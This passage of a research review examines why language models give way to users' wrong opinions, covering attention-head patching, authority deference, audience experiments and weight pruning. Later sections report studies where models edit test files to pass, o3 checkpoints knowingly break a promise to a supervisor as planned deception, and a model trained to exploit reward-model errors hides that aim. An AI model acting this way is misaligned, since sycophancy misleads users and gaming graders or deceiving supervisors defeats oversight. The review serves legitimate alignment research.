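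Copying can also make a model say something false. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with the wrong labels, such as vegetables labelled "sport". The models tended to reproduce the wrong labels rather than make random errors. Removing five heads that attended to these labels closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples, and hardly affected performance when the examples were correct. These prompts contained no user for the model to please, so a similar circuit could plausibly explain the helium case.

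### Where the opinion enters

Chen and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which have roughly seven to nine billion parameters. They gave each model three versions of every question:

- The plain version has the question and four lettered options, and the model correctly answers D, helium.
- The opinion version adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers B, hydrogen.
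- The label-swapped version has no opinion but exchanges the two letters, so that B now stands for helium. The model answers B, which is correct.

The model's answer changes from D to B in both of the last two versions, but only the opinion version has misled it. Parts of the model that matter in both versions are probably involved in how it normally picks an option, while those that matter only in the opinion version probably have to do with the opinion.

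To find these parts, the researchers used patching. They took the model's activity at the last token of the plain prompt, at a single layer, and put it in the same place in one of the other runs. They then measured how far the model moved back towards D:

recovery = (D's lead after patching − D's lead before patching) ÷ (D's lead in the plain run − D's lead before patching)

D's lead is the model's score for D minus its score for B. Suppose D leads by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 when the user gives an opinion. If patching a layer puts D ahead by 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.5. A recovery of 1 would mean the patch had completely undone the change.

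In Llama, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where recovery jumped. This suggests that the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards. Patching the opinion run began to work around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token and was already affecting the outcome several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

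Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, seem at first to put the change later. They tested seven models of similar size, which agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, a figure that includes questions the models might have got wrong anyway. They used the logit lens, which shows what a model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. In the same Llama model, the opinion and plain versions diverged around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion in the prompt, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer.

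The two results are compatible. The logit lens detects information only once it is in the form of an answer. Chen and colleagues also saw the preferences separate after layer 16 when they used it, and found the earlier stage only by patching. Wang and colleagues also tried patching, and an extended version of their paper (2025) reports that it reduced Llama's agreement by 36%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last by their numbering, where the answer is nearly finished, so this result can't show how the opinion entered the computation.

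Chen and colleagues next patched one attention head at a time. Heads from layer 17 onwards affected both the opinion version and the label-swapped version, as we would expect if they retrieve answers in general. Some earlier heads had an effect only when the user gave an opinion. Probes could easily read the user's answer from these "opinion heads" but were much worse at reading the correct one.

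This analysis used only questions on which the model had switched to the user's answer. Patching four opinion heads in Llama reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where patching ten heads reduced it to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

So far, all of this is compatible with copying. An opinion head could simply be an induction head that carries the letter B forward.

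### Taking the word away

To rule this out, Chen and colleagues replaced the letter with a description. For example, the user referred to hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element. Another language model wrote the descriptions, each of which had to fit one wrong option and no other.

If the models were only copying tokens from the user's opinion, they should have stopped switching when the user gave a description instead of the letter. All three switched on a larger share of questions than they did with the letter. With the letter, Llama switched on 32.8% of the questions it had shown it could answer. The absence of a large fall is evidence against mere token copying, but we shouldn't read much into the increase itself, because a description may make the user sound more knowledgeable than a bare letter does.

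The effect of patching each of Llama's early heads with the description correlated strongly with the effect of patching it with the letter (r = 0.86), and eight of the ten most important heads were the same. Eight of the top ten were also the same when the model answered trivia questions without options, and when the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed another.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tested directly for induction heads by showing the model a string of random tokens twice. During the second pass, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one in the first pass and make that token more likely to come next. Seven of Llama's 1,024 heads scored in the top 5% on both measures, but none of its ten main opinion heads did. A few opinion heads in Mistral and Gemma attended to the right token, but none scored highly on copying it.

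However, a head that does poorly on random tokens could still copy meaningful words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models have separate heads for copying tokens and for copying the meanings of whole words. With 32 token-copying heads switched off, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. The heads that copy meanings also help models translate words and find synonyms. Such a head might respond to a description of hydrogen much as it would to the word "hydrogen", so rewording the opinion rules out token copying but not the copying of meanings.

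Another experiment by Chen and colleagues makes this less likely for the opinion heads. They took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. If the head carried the meaning of the user's answer, this should have made that answer more probable in the unrelated question. The answer-retrieval heads had this effect, but the opinion heads' effect was only about a fifth as large. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference, something like "the answer this user chose", which later layers use to find the answer in the prompt. The opinion heads' small effect could mean that they also carry some of the answer's content.

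### Persuasion without the name

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control with longer arguments in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave four models a multiple-choice question with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In one condition, they replaced the name of that answer with a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The models then chose the wrong answer less often. The rate fell from 42.5% to 30.7% in Llama 3 8B and from 53.0% to 21.0% in Qwen3 4B.

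The passages were clearly more persuasive with the name, but they still had some effect without it. Copying might account for part of the drop. The models may also have sometimes failed to work out whom the description meant, which would weaken the passage's effect even on a model that never copies. We can't distinguish these explanations using the edited passages alone. We also don't know why removing the name weakened persuasion here but not in Chen and colleagues' experiment, since the models, questions and prompts all differed.

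Sun and colleagues did find copying at a later stage, where a few "decision heads" attend to one of the options and copy its identity into the model's answer. The main decision head in Llama 3 8B is in layer 17, the same depth at which Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins in Llama 3.1. Changing only where this head attended raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, nearly as much as replacing its whole output (47 points). Heads in earlier layers attend to key words in the passage and change how strongly the decision head attends to each option.

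On this account, a model copies from the list of options even when it answers correctly and nobody has given an opinion. Saying that it copied "hydrogen" therefore doesn't explain why the decision head attended to hydrogen instead of helium.

### When the user suggests no answer

Chen and colleagues also had the user reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without proposing another answer. The pattern of important heads in Llama looked quite different from the pattern when the user did propose one. The correlation between the two was only 0.27, and they shared four of their top ten heads.

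Several of the heads that mattered only after this challenge strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, so the model picks another option. On questions they could answer correctly, Llama changed its answer 38.6% of the time, Mistral 10.7% and Gemma 0.8%. Gemma's low rate left only 12 usable examples, too few to analyse its heads.

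This counts against one simple mechanism for all agreement, but less clearly against a single motive. A model that wanted to please the user might use one set of heads to adopt a suggestion and another to drop its own answer. To support the idea of a single motive, researchers would need to find a state that influences both sets, such as an expectation that the user will be displeased. Otherwise, two separate habits would explain the results just as well.

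### An opinion head is not an approval head

In all of Chen and colleagues' opinion prompts, the user gives the answer they would presumably like to hear, so a head that represents the user's opinion would look the same as one that represents what would please the user. A prompt could separate the two by having the user say, "I think it's hydrogen, but I've bet my brother that it's helium." If the head still points to hydrogen, it is tracking the opinion, but if it points to helium, it may be tracking what the user hopes for.

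Some of the opinion heads respond to a stated answer even when there is no user. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama, inserting "The answer is (B)" into text with no conversation. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same as in the assistant version when the wording matched. The ten strongest heads in the assistant had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, whereas the answer-retrieval heads had hardly changed. Later training seems to have amplified an existing response to stated answers. It could have done so by teaching the model to want approval, to agree by habit, or to trust users too much, and the results fit all three explanations equally well.

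The decision heads aren't specific to pleasing people either. Sun and colleagues found that they also respond when a web page contains an instruction to choose it over its competitors, and when a passage supplies good evidence. In the second test, the models read an ambiguous story and then a version with enough information to answer the question. Copying the main Llama head's output from the informative version into the ambiguous one produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases. The head seems to help the model use its context in general, whether or not it should.

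This fits excessive in-context updating well, but a model that sought approval would presumably need the same mechanism to turn its choice into an answer. Finding how an opinion reaches the answer doesn't show why the model gives that opinion so much weight, or whether it matters who holds it.

### How far the result reaches

The case against token copying is strong for these models and this kind of question, but weaker for much larger models, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. Yin and Steinhardt found that the relative importance of different heads changed with model size even among those with up to seven billion parameters, so we can't assume that the same circuit carries opinions in a leading commercial model.

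Chen and colleagues also kept only questions that a model answered correctly, still answered correctly when they swapped the options, and got wrong when given at least one stated opinion. If several wrong opinions changed the answer, they used the one with the strongest effect. This was sensible for studying how the switch happens, but the results don't cover questions where no stated opinion changed the model's answer, or those where the model was unsure to begin with.

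The rewording test also used only multiple-choice questions. The opinion heads carried over to trivia questions without options, but the user named the answer in those questions. Sun and colleagues' experiments were all multiple choice. Neither study shows whether a model that overpraises a poem is repeating praise from the prompt.

### Running the test without access to the model's internals

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run the rewording test. A question without options is best, because "hydrogen" then need not appear in the prompt at all. For example, we could ask which element astronomers detected in sunlight before anyone found it on Earth. The answer is helium. In separate conversations, we would add one of these sentences, or nothing:

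- Named opinion: "I believe the answer is hydrogen."
- Described opinion: "I believe the answer is the lightest element of all."
- Word without an opinion: "The answer to the previous question was hydrogen."

We should also ask the model, in another conversation, to name the lightest element. If it can't, it may ignore the described opinion because it doesn't understand the description.

Suppose the model says "hydrogen" in 40% of replies when the prompt gives an opinion that names it, 38% when the opinion only describes it, and almost never otherwise. Token copying would then explain very little. If the rates were instead 40% for the named opinion, 5% for the described one, and 35% when the prompt contains the word but no opinion, copying would be the best explanation. A lower rate for the described opinion would be harder to interpret on its own, because a description can also make an opinion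 less clear or forceful.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that models adopted an answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when the user's objection named it. But naming an answer both gives the model a word to copy and tells it what the user thinks, so comparing a named opinion with "Are you sure?" can't separate the two effects. Separating them requires an objection that describes the user's opinion without naming the answer.

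In their experiments, moving the instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the original question made one model give way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. Because such details can easily distort the result, everything except the sentence under test should stay the same. They also sampled 20 replies to each prompt, because a model that gives way a fifth of the time will usually appear firm in a single reply. We would also need many questions, since one badly chosen description could decide the result.

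If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning must also be checked as a source of copied words. The model may turn "the lightest element of all" into "hydrogen" in its reasoning and then copy the word into its reply. Copying would explain how the word reached the reply, but the model must have produced it in the reasoning some other way.

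## Testing whether the user matters as a source or as an audience

A user who says "I believe the answer is hydrogen" is both a source of information, however weak, and the audience for the reply. Rewording the claim to describe hydrogen instead of naming it changes neither role. To separate the roles, we can keep the claim and change who makes it, or keep the user's claim and change who will see the answer.

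Shapira and colleagues did both in October 2026. They argue that factual sycophancy is mostly in-context updating that gives the user's word too much weight, and that approval-seeking explains less of it than people assume. Their evidence for updating is strong, but their evidence against approval-seeking is weaker, mainly because of what they told the models about scoring.

### The same claim from different sources

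The source experiment used two frontier models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two from OpenAI, the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, choosing the one that another model found most plausible. They credited this option to one of several sources:

- the user, who gave no reason ("I believe the answer is ...")
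- a neutral third party, such as a friend the user had talked to
- an expert, such as a professor who teaches the subject
- a reference work, such as a standard textbook
- several experts or references that agreed independently
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

All of these sources led models to abandon correct answers. The credible ones had this effect far more often than the user did, so a model can make this kind of mistake without being told what the user believes.

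A model that follows a textbook the user mentions could still be seeking approval, because the user probably believes the textbook. The lookup tool is a better test because the user has expressed no view for the model to agree with. The tool's answer was among the most influential, and most models shifted toward it nearly as much when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. This suggests that the models were responding to how strong a lookup result seems as evidence.

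Shapira and colleagues also put the user in conflict with another source. For example, a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user another, and the researchers then swapped the two options. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A model that mainly sought the user's approval should have sided with the user more often, unless it expected the user to defer to the professor too.

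In another version, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Neither token copying nor a wish to please the user predicts this without further assumptions.

A simple calculation shows how far a careful reasoner would move. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model considers helium 20 times as likely as hydrogen. A source that is right with probability p, and otherwise picks among the nine wrong options at random, then says hydrogen. The odds of hydrogen against helium should rise by this factor:

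9 × p ÷ (1 − p)

The factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 for one that is right 50% of the time, and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. Helium should therefore remain the better answer with the first two sources, but hydrogen should become about four times as likely as helium with the third. Following a very reliable source into an error can be reasonable, so these experiments don't show that every switch was a failure. It is clearer that the user's bare opinion gets too much weight, because it comes with no record of accuracy.

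One result favours a special role for the user, since an unsupported claim changed models' answers more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. We would expect this if models seek approval, but there are other explanations. "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was hydrogen" is hearsay that the user hasn't endorsed, so it may deserve less weight than a first-hand opinion. Training might also have taught models to rely on what users say, which is usually sensible when users describe their own code or symptoms.

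*BASIL* (2025) can make such comparisons more precise. It uses a Bayesian framework to separate sycophantic shifts from rational updating, and its measures don't require a known correct answer. But even a precise estimate of how much extra weight the model gives a user's opinion wouldn't show whether it does so out of trust, habit or a wish to please.

### Deference to authority

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) varied only the rank of the person making the claim. They gave three open models questions from US medical licensing exams, followed by a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The other hints attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student or a chief resident.

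The models deferred more to hints from higher-ranked people. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. Nobody had told the models how to rank these people. People who want approval also defer to rank, but usually when the higher-ranked person will find out, and the physician took no part in the conversation.

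A model can defer more to experts without weighing their evidence well. In one of Joswin and colleagues' examples, Gemma reasoned correctly that a diabetic patient's urine would have low pH and low bicarbonate, and chose the matching option. When a physician endorsed a different option, Gemma repeated this reasoning but chose the physician's option, which listed high bicarbonate. A doctor persuaded by a colleague would normally revise their reasoning or at least mention the disagreement.

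Joswin and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct option letter from the model's activity on questions without a hint. In Gemma, on questions where the physician's hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer. But 5% is well below the 25% expected by chance, so the probes must have been predicting the physician's letter instead. This could mean only that the model had settled on a different letter by then, and the bicarbonate example suggests that at least some of the relevant knowledge survived.

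Deference also depends on factors unrelated to evidence. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. The claim's content was the same in both positions, so how well supported it was can't explain the increase.

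The studies also disagree about how much expertise matters. Wang and colleagues found that a user's stated level of expertise made almost no difference, and that the models' internal activity barely distinguished one level from another. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, they also found more sycophancy when the opinion was in the first person than in the third. This seems to conflict with the strong influence of professors in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and made different comparisons. The third-person source in Wang and colleagues' study was a rewording of a user who claimed advanced expertise, whereas Shapira and colleagues compared a professor with a user who claimed none. Models may discount users' claims about their own credentials but take a third party's credentials seriously.

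### Changing who sees the answer

In the audience experiment, Shapira and colleagues kept the user's false claim in the prompt and changed who would see the answer. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see it and might respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user could never retrieve it, infer it or respond to it. A code in the system instructions marked the condition, and they reversed the meanings of the two codes across versions so that the code itself couldn't explain a difference between the conditions.

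To check that the models hadn't ignored these instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer, whether the user could respond, and what determined the score. Alongside the factual question, they also asked the models to choose between RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points in either case. The best choice was therefore RELAY when the user was the audience and SAFE when the grader was. In other versions, SAFE always earned more points, which would identify a model that chose RELAY whenever the user was the audience.

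On factual questions, the user's claim shifted models towards the wrong option by about the same amount whether the user or only the grader would see the answer. If these models had been agreeing mainly as a calculated attempt to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer.

However, Shapira and colleagues told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect the score. A model that sought the user's approval only because approval usually leads to a good score would have no reason to agree, even when the user was watching. The experiment therefore shows that agreement doesn't depend on the audience when models are told that approval won't affect the score. To test whether it does when approval might affect the score, an experimenter could leave out the scoring rule, or tell some models that the user's rating would decide the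 score, and then hide the answer from the user in half the trials.

The models also had to answer with a single letter. A person who wanted to please someone without lying might say that hydrogen was a very reasonable guess, but these models couldn't do that. The result may not apply to ordinary conversations, where a model can adjust its tone as well as its answer.

A habit of agreeing with users could persist under both the private grader and the scoring rule. Suppose raters rewarded a model for agreeing with users in thousands of training conversations, and the model always had an audience in them. Training would have given it no reason to learn to check for an audience before agreeing. It might use the fact that this answer is private to choose SAFE, and still say "hydrogen".

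The earlier worked example gave an approval-seeking model a 0.7 probability of agreeing less when the user couldn't see the answer. That is too high here, because the models were also told that approval didn't count. If we use 0.4 instead, and keep 0.1 for copying, finding no drop in agreement multiplies the odds of approval-seeking against copying by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 6. When we compare approval-seeking with a trained habit, for which the probability of a drop was 0.35, the factor is 0.6 ÷ 0.65, so the result barely distinguishes the two. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show why the result is evidence against approval-seeking but not evidence for updating over habit.

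If the models believed that the grader in the private condition rewarded only correct answers, then either the user's claim changed what they took to be correct or something other than the score influenced their answers.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues then asked whether deference to users and useful updating depend on the same parts of a model. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights are public.

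The researchers collected 512 examples per model in which it gave way to a user, half after the user suggested a wrong answer and half after the user merely doubted the right one. For each weight, they estimated what would happen if they set it to zero:

predicted change in loss = −(weight) × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

The loss rises as the model becomes less likely to give the sycophantic reply, so a large positive score means that removing the weight should reduce sycophancy. The researchers protected weights that seemed important for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. None of the examples contained a claim from an expert, a textbook or a tool.

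On new questions with the same kinds of prompts, Llama gave way to the user 57.4% of the time before this pruning and 37.5% after it. Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Both pruned models still did about as well as before on most general tests. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect on how often it gave way.

Pruning also weakened useful updating. When a reliable source named the correct answer to a question that Llama had got wrong, the claim raised the log-odds of that answer by 6.14 before pruning, but by only 2.86 afterwards. The pruned models could still learn from examples in the prompt what made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" meant, so they were still using their context, but they had become less responsive to claims about the answer, whoever made them. The models that deferred least to users in the behavioural tests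 also tended to be the least likely to accept good corrections.

The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set (38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen). When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the overlap was 84.7% and 69.9%, roughly the most one could expect. A set chosen for recalling facts shared 1% or less. So the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights, though most of the weights in each set were different.

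The role of the shared weights is less clear. They might help the model treat claims as evidence, or they might respond to any sentence that singles out one option. Some support for the second possibility comes from prompts in which the user expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Although a wish is not evidence about chemistry, Llama gave the wrong option 57.7% of the time, about as often as when the user stated a belief, and Qwen gave it 73.6% of the time, much more often than with a belief. Pruning reduced these rates to 38.7% for Llama and 36.0% for Qwen.

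The wishes are also the best evidence for approval-seeking in these experiments. Excessive updating doesn't easily explain why a model would follow a user who claims to know nothing and only hopes for a certain answer. However, "Please let it be hydrogen" is close to an instruction, and a model that follows instructions would comply even if it weren't seeking approval. The models were also small, and Shapira and colleagues didn't combine the wishes with a private audience. That would be a good next test, because an answer the user will never see can't please them.

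*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives a reason to treat deference to users separately from deference to other sources. It compares "According to the verified source, the answer is ..." with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is ...", using the same wrong answer in both. Citing the verified source overturned 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most models it had a larger effect than the user's claim.

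They then looked for a pattern of internal activity, called a direction, that distinguished prompts with each kind of endorsement from neutral ones. They removed each direction by subtracting that pattern while the model ran. The table shows how removal changed the rate of agreement with a wrong answer, in percentage points, for the three models with interpretable results.

| Model | Source direction removed: agreement with source | Source direction removed: agreement with user | User direction removed: agreement with source | User direction removed: agreement with user |
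|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction or the source direction mainly affected how the model responded to that kind of endorsement. In OLMo, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions were nearly parallel in all these models. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both contain a large shared part, which represents the fact that someone endorsed an answer, and a small part specific to who endorsed it. They haven't isolated the shared part.

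This would fit the partial overlap in weights that Shapira and colleagues found. It would also allow for something specific to the user, though not necessarily a wish for approval. A model could keep track of who made a claim simply because it treats some speakers as more reliable than others.

### When there is no claim to update on

In-context updating is a much less natural explanation of social sycophancy. If a user describes a quarrel and the model replies that the user's feelings are completely valid, the user may have made no factual claim for the model to accept. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two explanations predict different replies. A user says, "I think I did something wrong", and the model answers that they did what was right for them. A model that gave the user's opinion too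 much weight would have agreed that they had done wrong.

Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with positive feedback or social sycophancy. Removing weights to reduce factual sycophancy barely changed Llama's average score for positive feedback on maths, arguments and poems (49.4 to 49.9), but Qwen's rose from 42.2 to 47.9. On open-ended questions from ELEPHANT, Llama's average rate of social sycophancy fell only from 93.7% to 92.7%. Because this measure is yes-or-no and the rates are so high, it might miss replies that still validate the user but less strongly, so a weak connection remains possible.

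In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues tested whether models were expressing a moral view or siding with whoever was speaking. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all cases where readers had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, in 48% of cases, the 11 models told both people that they were not in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for Gemini, and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

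If a model tells each person in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, it has no consistent moral view of the quarrel, but it may not be seeking approval. People usually describe their own conduct sympathetically, and the model may be relying too heavily on each person's account as evidence of what happened. To separate the two explanations, we need to keep the events the same and change whether the person asking took part in them.

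Cheng and colleagues came close to this when they rewrote the posts in the third person as a possible fix. After the rewriting, the share of cases in which Llama 3.3 70B gave emotional validation to both sides fell from 57% to 4%, but the share in which it cleared both sides barely changed, from 67% to 68%. GPT-4o changed in a similar way. It validated both sides in 29% of cases, down from 69%, and cleared both in 35%, down from 40%.

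The comforting language seems to depend heavily on whether the model is talking to the person in the story, while the verdict mostly doesn't. Excessive belief in the story could explain the verdicts but not easily the comforting language, since the story was the same. This is better evidence that the audience matters than anything in the factual experiments, but comforting the person you're talking to is also ordinary politeness, which a model could have learned as a habit.

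An audience test for social sycophancy could keep the user's first-person account unchanged and tell the model either that the user will read the reply or that only a researcher will. If the model still says that the user's feelings are completely valid when only the researcher will read it, it is unlikely to be saying so to please the user. If it stops saying so, politeness and approval-seeking both remain possible explanations, and to tell them apart the experimenter would next need a user who plainly dislikes being comforted.

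## Testing whether behaviour follows beliefs about what is approved

One test of approval-seeking is to change what the model believes its approver likes and see whether its behaviour changes too. This is more direct than hiding a reply from the user, which leaves the model's beliefs about what the user likes unchanged. In July 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported such a test, in which the approver was a grader. Some versions of OpenAI's o3 often did what they believed the grader wanted, even when they had also learned that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

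### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues call their method contrastive synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where some claim is true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text, much as in pretraining. That model comes to treat the claim as a fact, so later prompts don't have to mention it.

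Most of the claims were about harmless matters of style in the programming language Python. For example, a programmer can build a list with a loop that adds one item at a time, or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. In a matching set, users prefer loops. One copy of the model trains on both sets, about 9,200 documents in all, and another copy trains on documents that swap the two preferences. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the researchers calculate:

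grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

If the two rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A fixed habit of writing comprehensions can't explain this gap, because it would give both copies the same rate. A tendency to use whatever style the model has recently read about can't explain it either, because each copy reads equally about both styles. A model that served users would have a negative gap, because users always want the opposite of what the grader wants.

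A model that learns what one party wants may assume that another party wants the same. Giving the second party the opposite preference guards against this belief transfer. The grader's preference conflicted with that of users, that of OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU regulation. The regulation was a control, since it should matter little to a model that is writing code.

The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. With the preferences in its user prompt, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another. Both gaps became slightly negative when the researchers added a short label that made the prompt look like a test.

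### Trying the method on models with a known aim

Nobody knows in advance which party an ordinary model tries to please, so Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed.

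On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader more strongly, and training shifted it towards users on every set. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model's aim than at ranking the parties it might try to please.

A harder test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing programming tests by any means. Both learned to edit the test files, which is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A reward hacker isn't necessarily reward-seeking, because it may only have learned a trick. But when the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5,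 an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models followed the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to any authority they had read about. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain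 on some others, including a set of standard programming exercises.

The researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a task that required a certain tool, but to get access, the model had to promise its supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it.

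| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. In one example, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader runs tests, which would fail if the model kept its promise. It described its plan as deception and carried it out. In a second test, the late checkpoint faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. Its behaviour there also depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader.

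The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so only learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because reading anything about honesty made honesty more salient. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate.

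### A model taught what reward models like

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model the aim of pleasing its grader. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and mark down advice to see a doctor. They then used example replies and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and removed any example in which one of the other five could have come up.

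After this training, the model also exploited the five held-out errors much more often than before. One of these errors was that reward models supposedly like poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. Learning to put chocolate in recipes gives a model no practice at writing such stanzas, so a list of 47 trained habits doesn't predict this behaviour. The aim of doing whatever reward models like predicts all 52 behaviours, if the model knows about the errors. It is also a much shorter description than a list, which counts in its favour by Dennett's standard.

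Both stages of training contributed to this behaviour. A model trained only on the documents exploited errors about as often as the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model given only the later training exploited them far less than the model given both.

However, a model following the rule "do everything listed in those documents" would also have exploited the held-out errors. To check this, Marks and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which reported an error that wasn't on the list, such as a preference for unnecessary blocks of code. They then asked about one of the other articles. A model that had become generally suggestible might adopt any preference it read about, so they also used articles about the preferences of four other groups, such as mathematicians. The model adopted the reward models' preferences more often than those of the other groups, a difference that had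 been close to zero before the later training.

The researchers had also trained the model to hide its aim, and they asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could search the training data succeeded. The fourth could only send prompts, and it failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. Among other difficulties, it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour separately. So we may not be able to tell an aim from a list of habits by looking at examples of a model's behaviour, unless we also know which behaviours training rewarded.

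The Anthropic study is a positive control. It shows that a model can learn to pursue whatever it believes reward models rate highly, and that researchers can use held-out errors to detect this. It doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. The o3 results are better evidence on that question, because that run was meant to make the model more capable.

### Could the documents have taught the behaviour directly?

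Invented documents can change what a model does without giving it a new aim. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it, but contained no demonstrations. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first kind and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In a separate test, a version of Claude Haiku trained on the first kind also agreed more with users' political views. These models may just have been acting as the documents said Claude acts.

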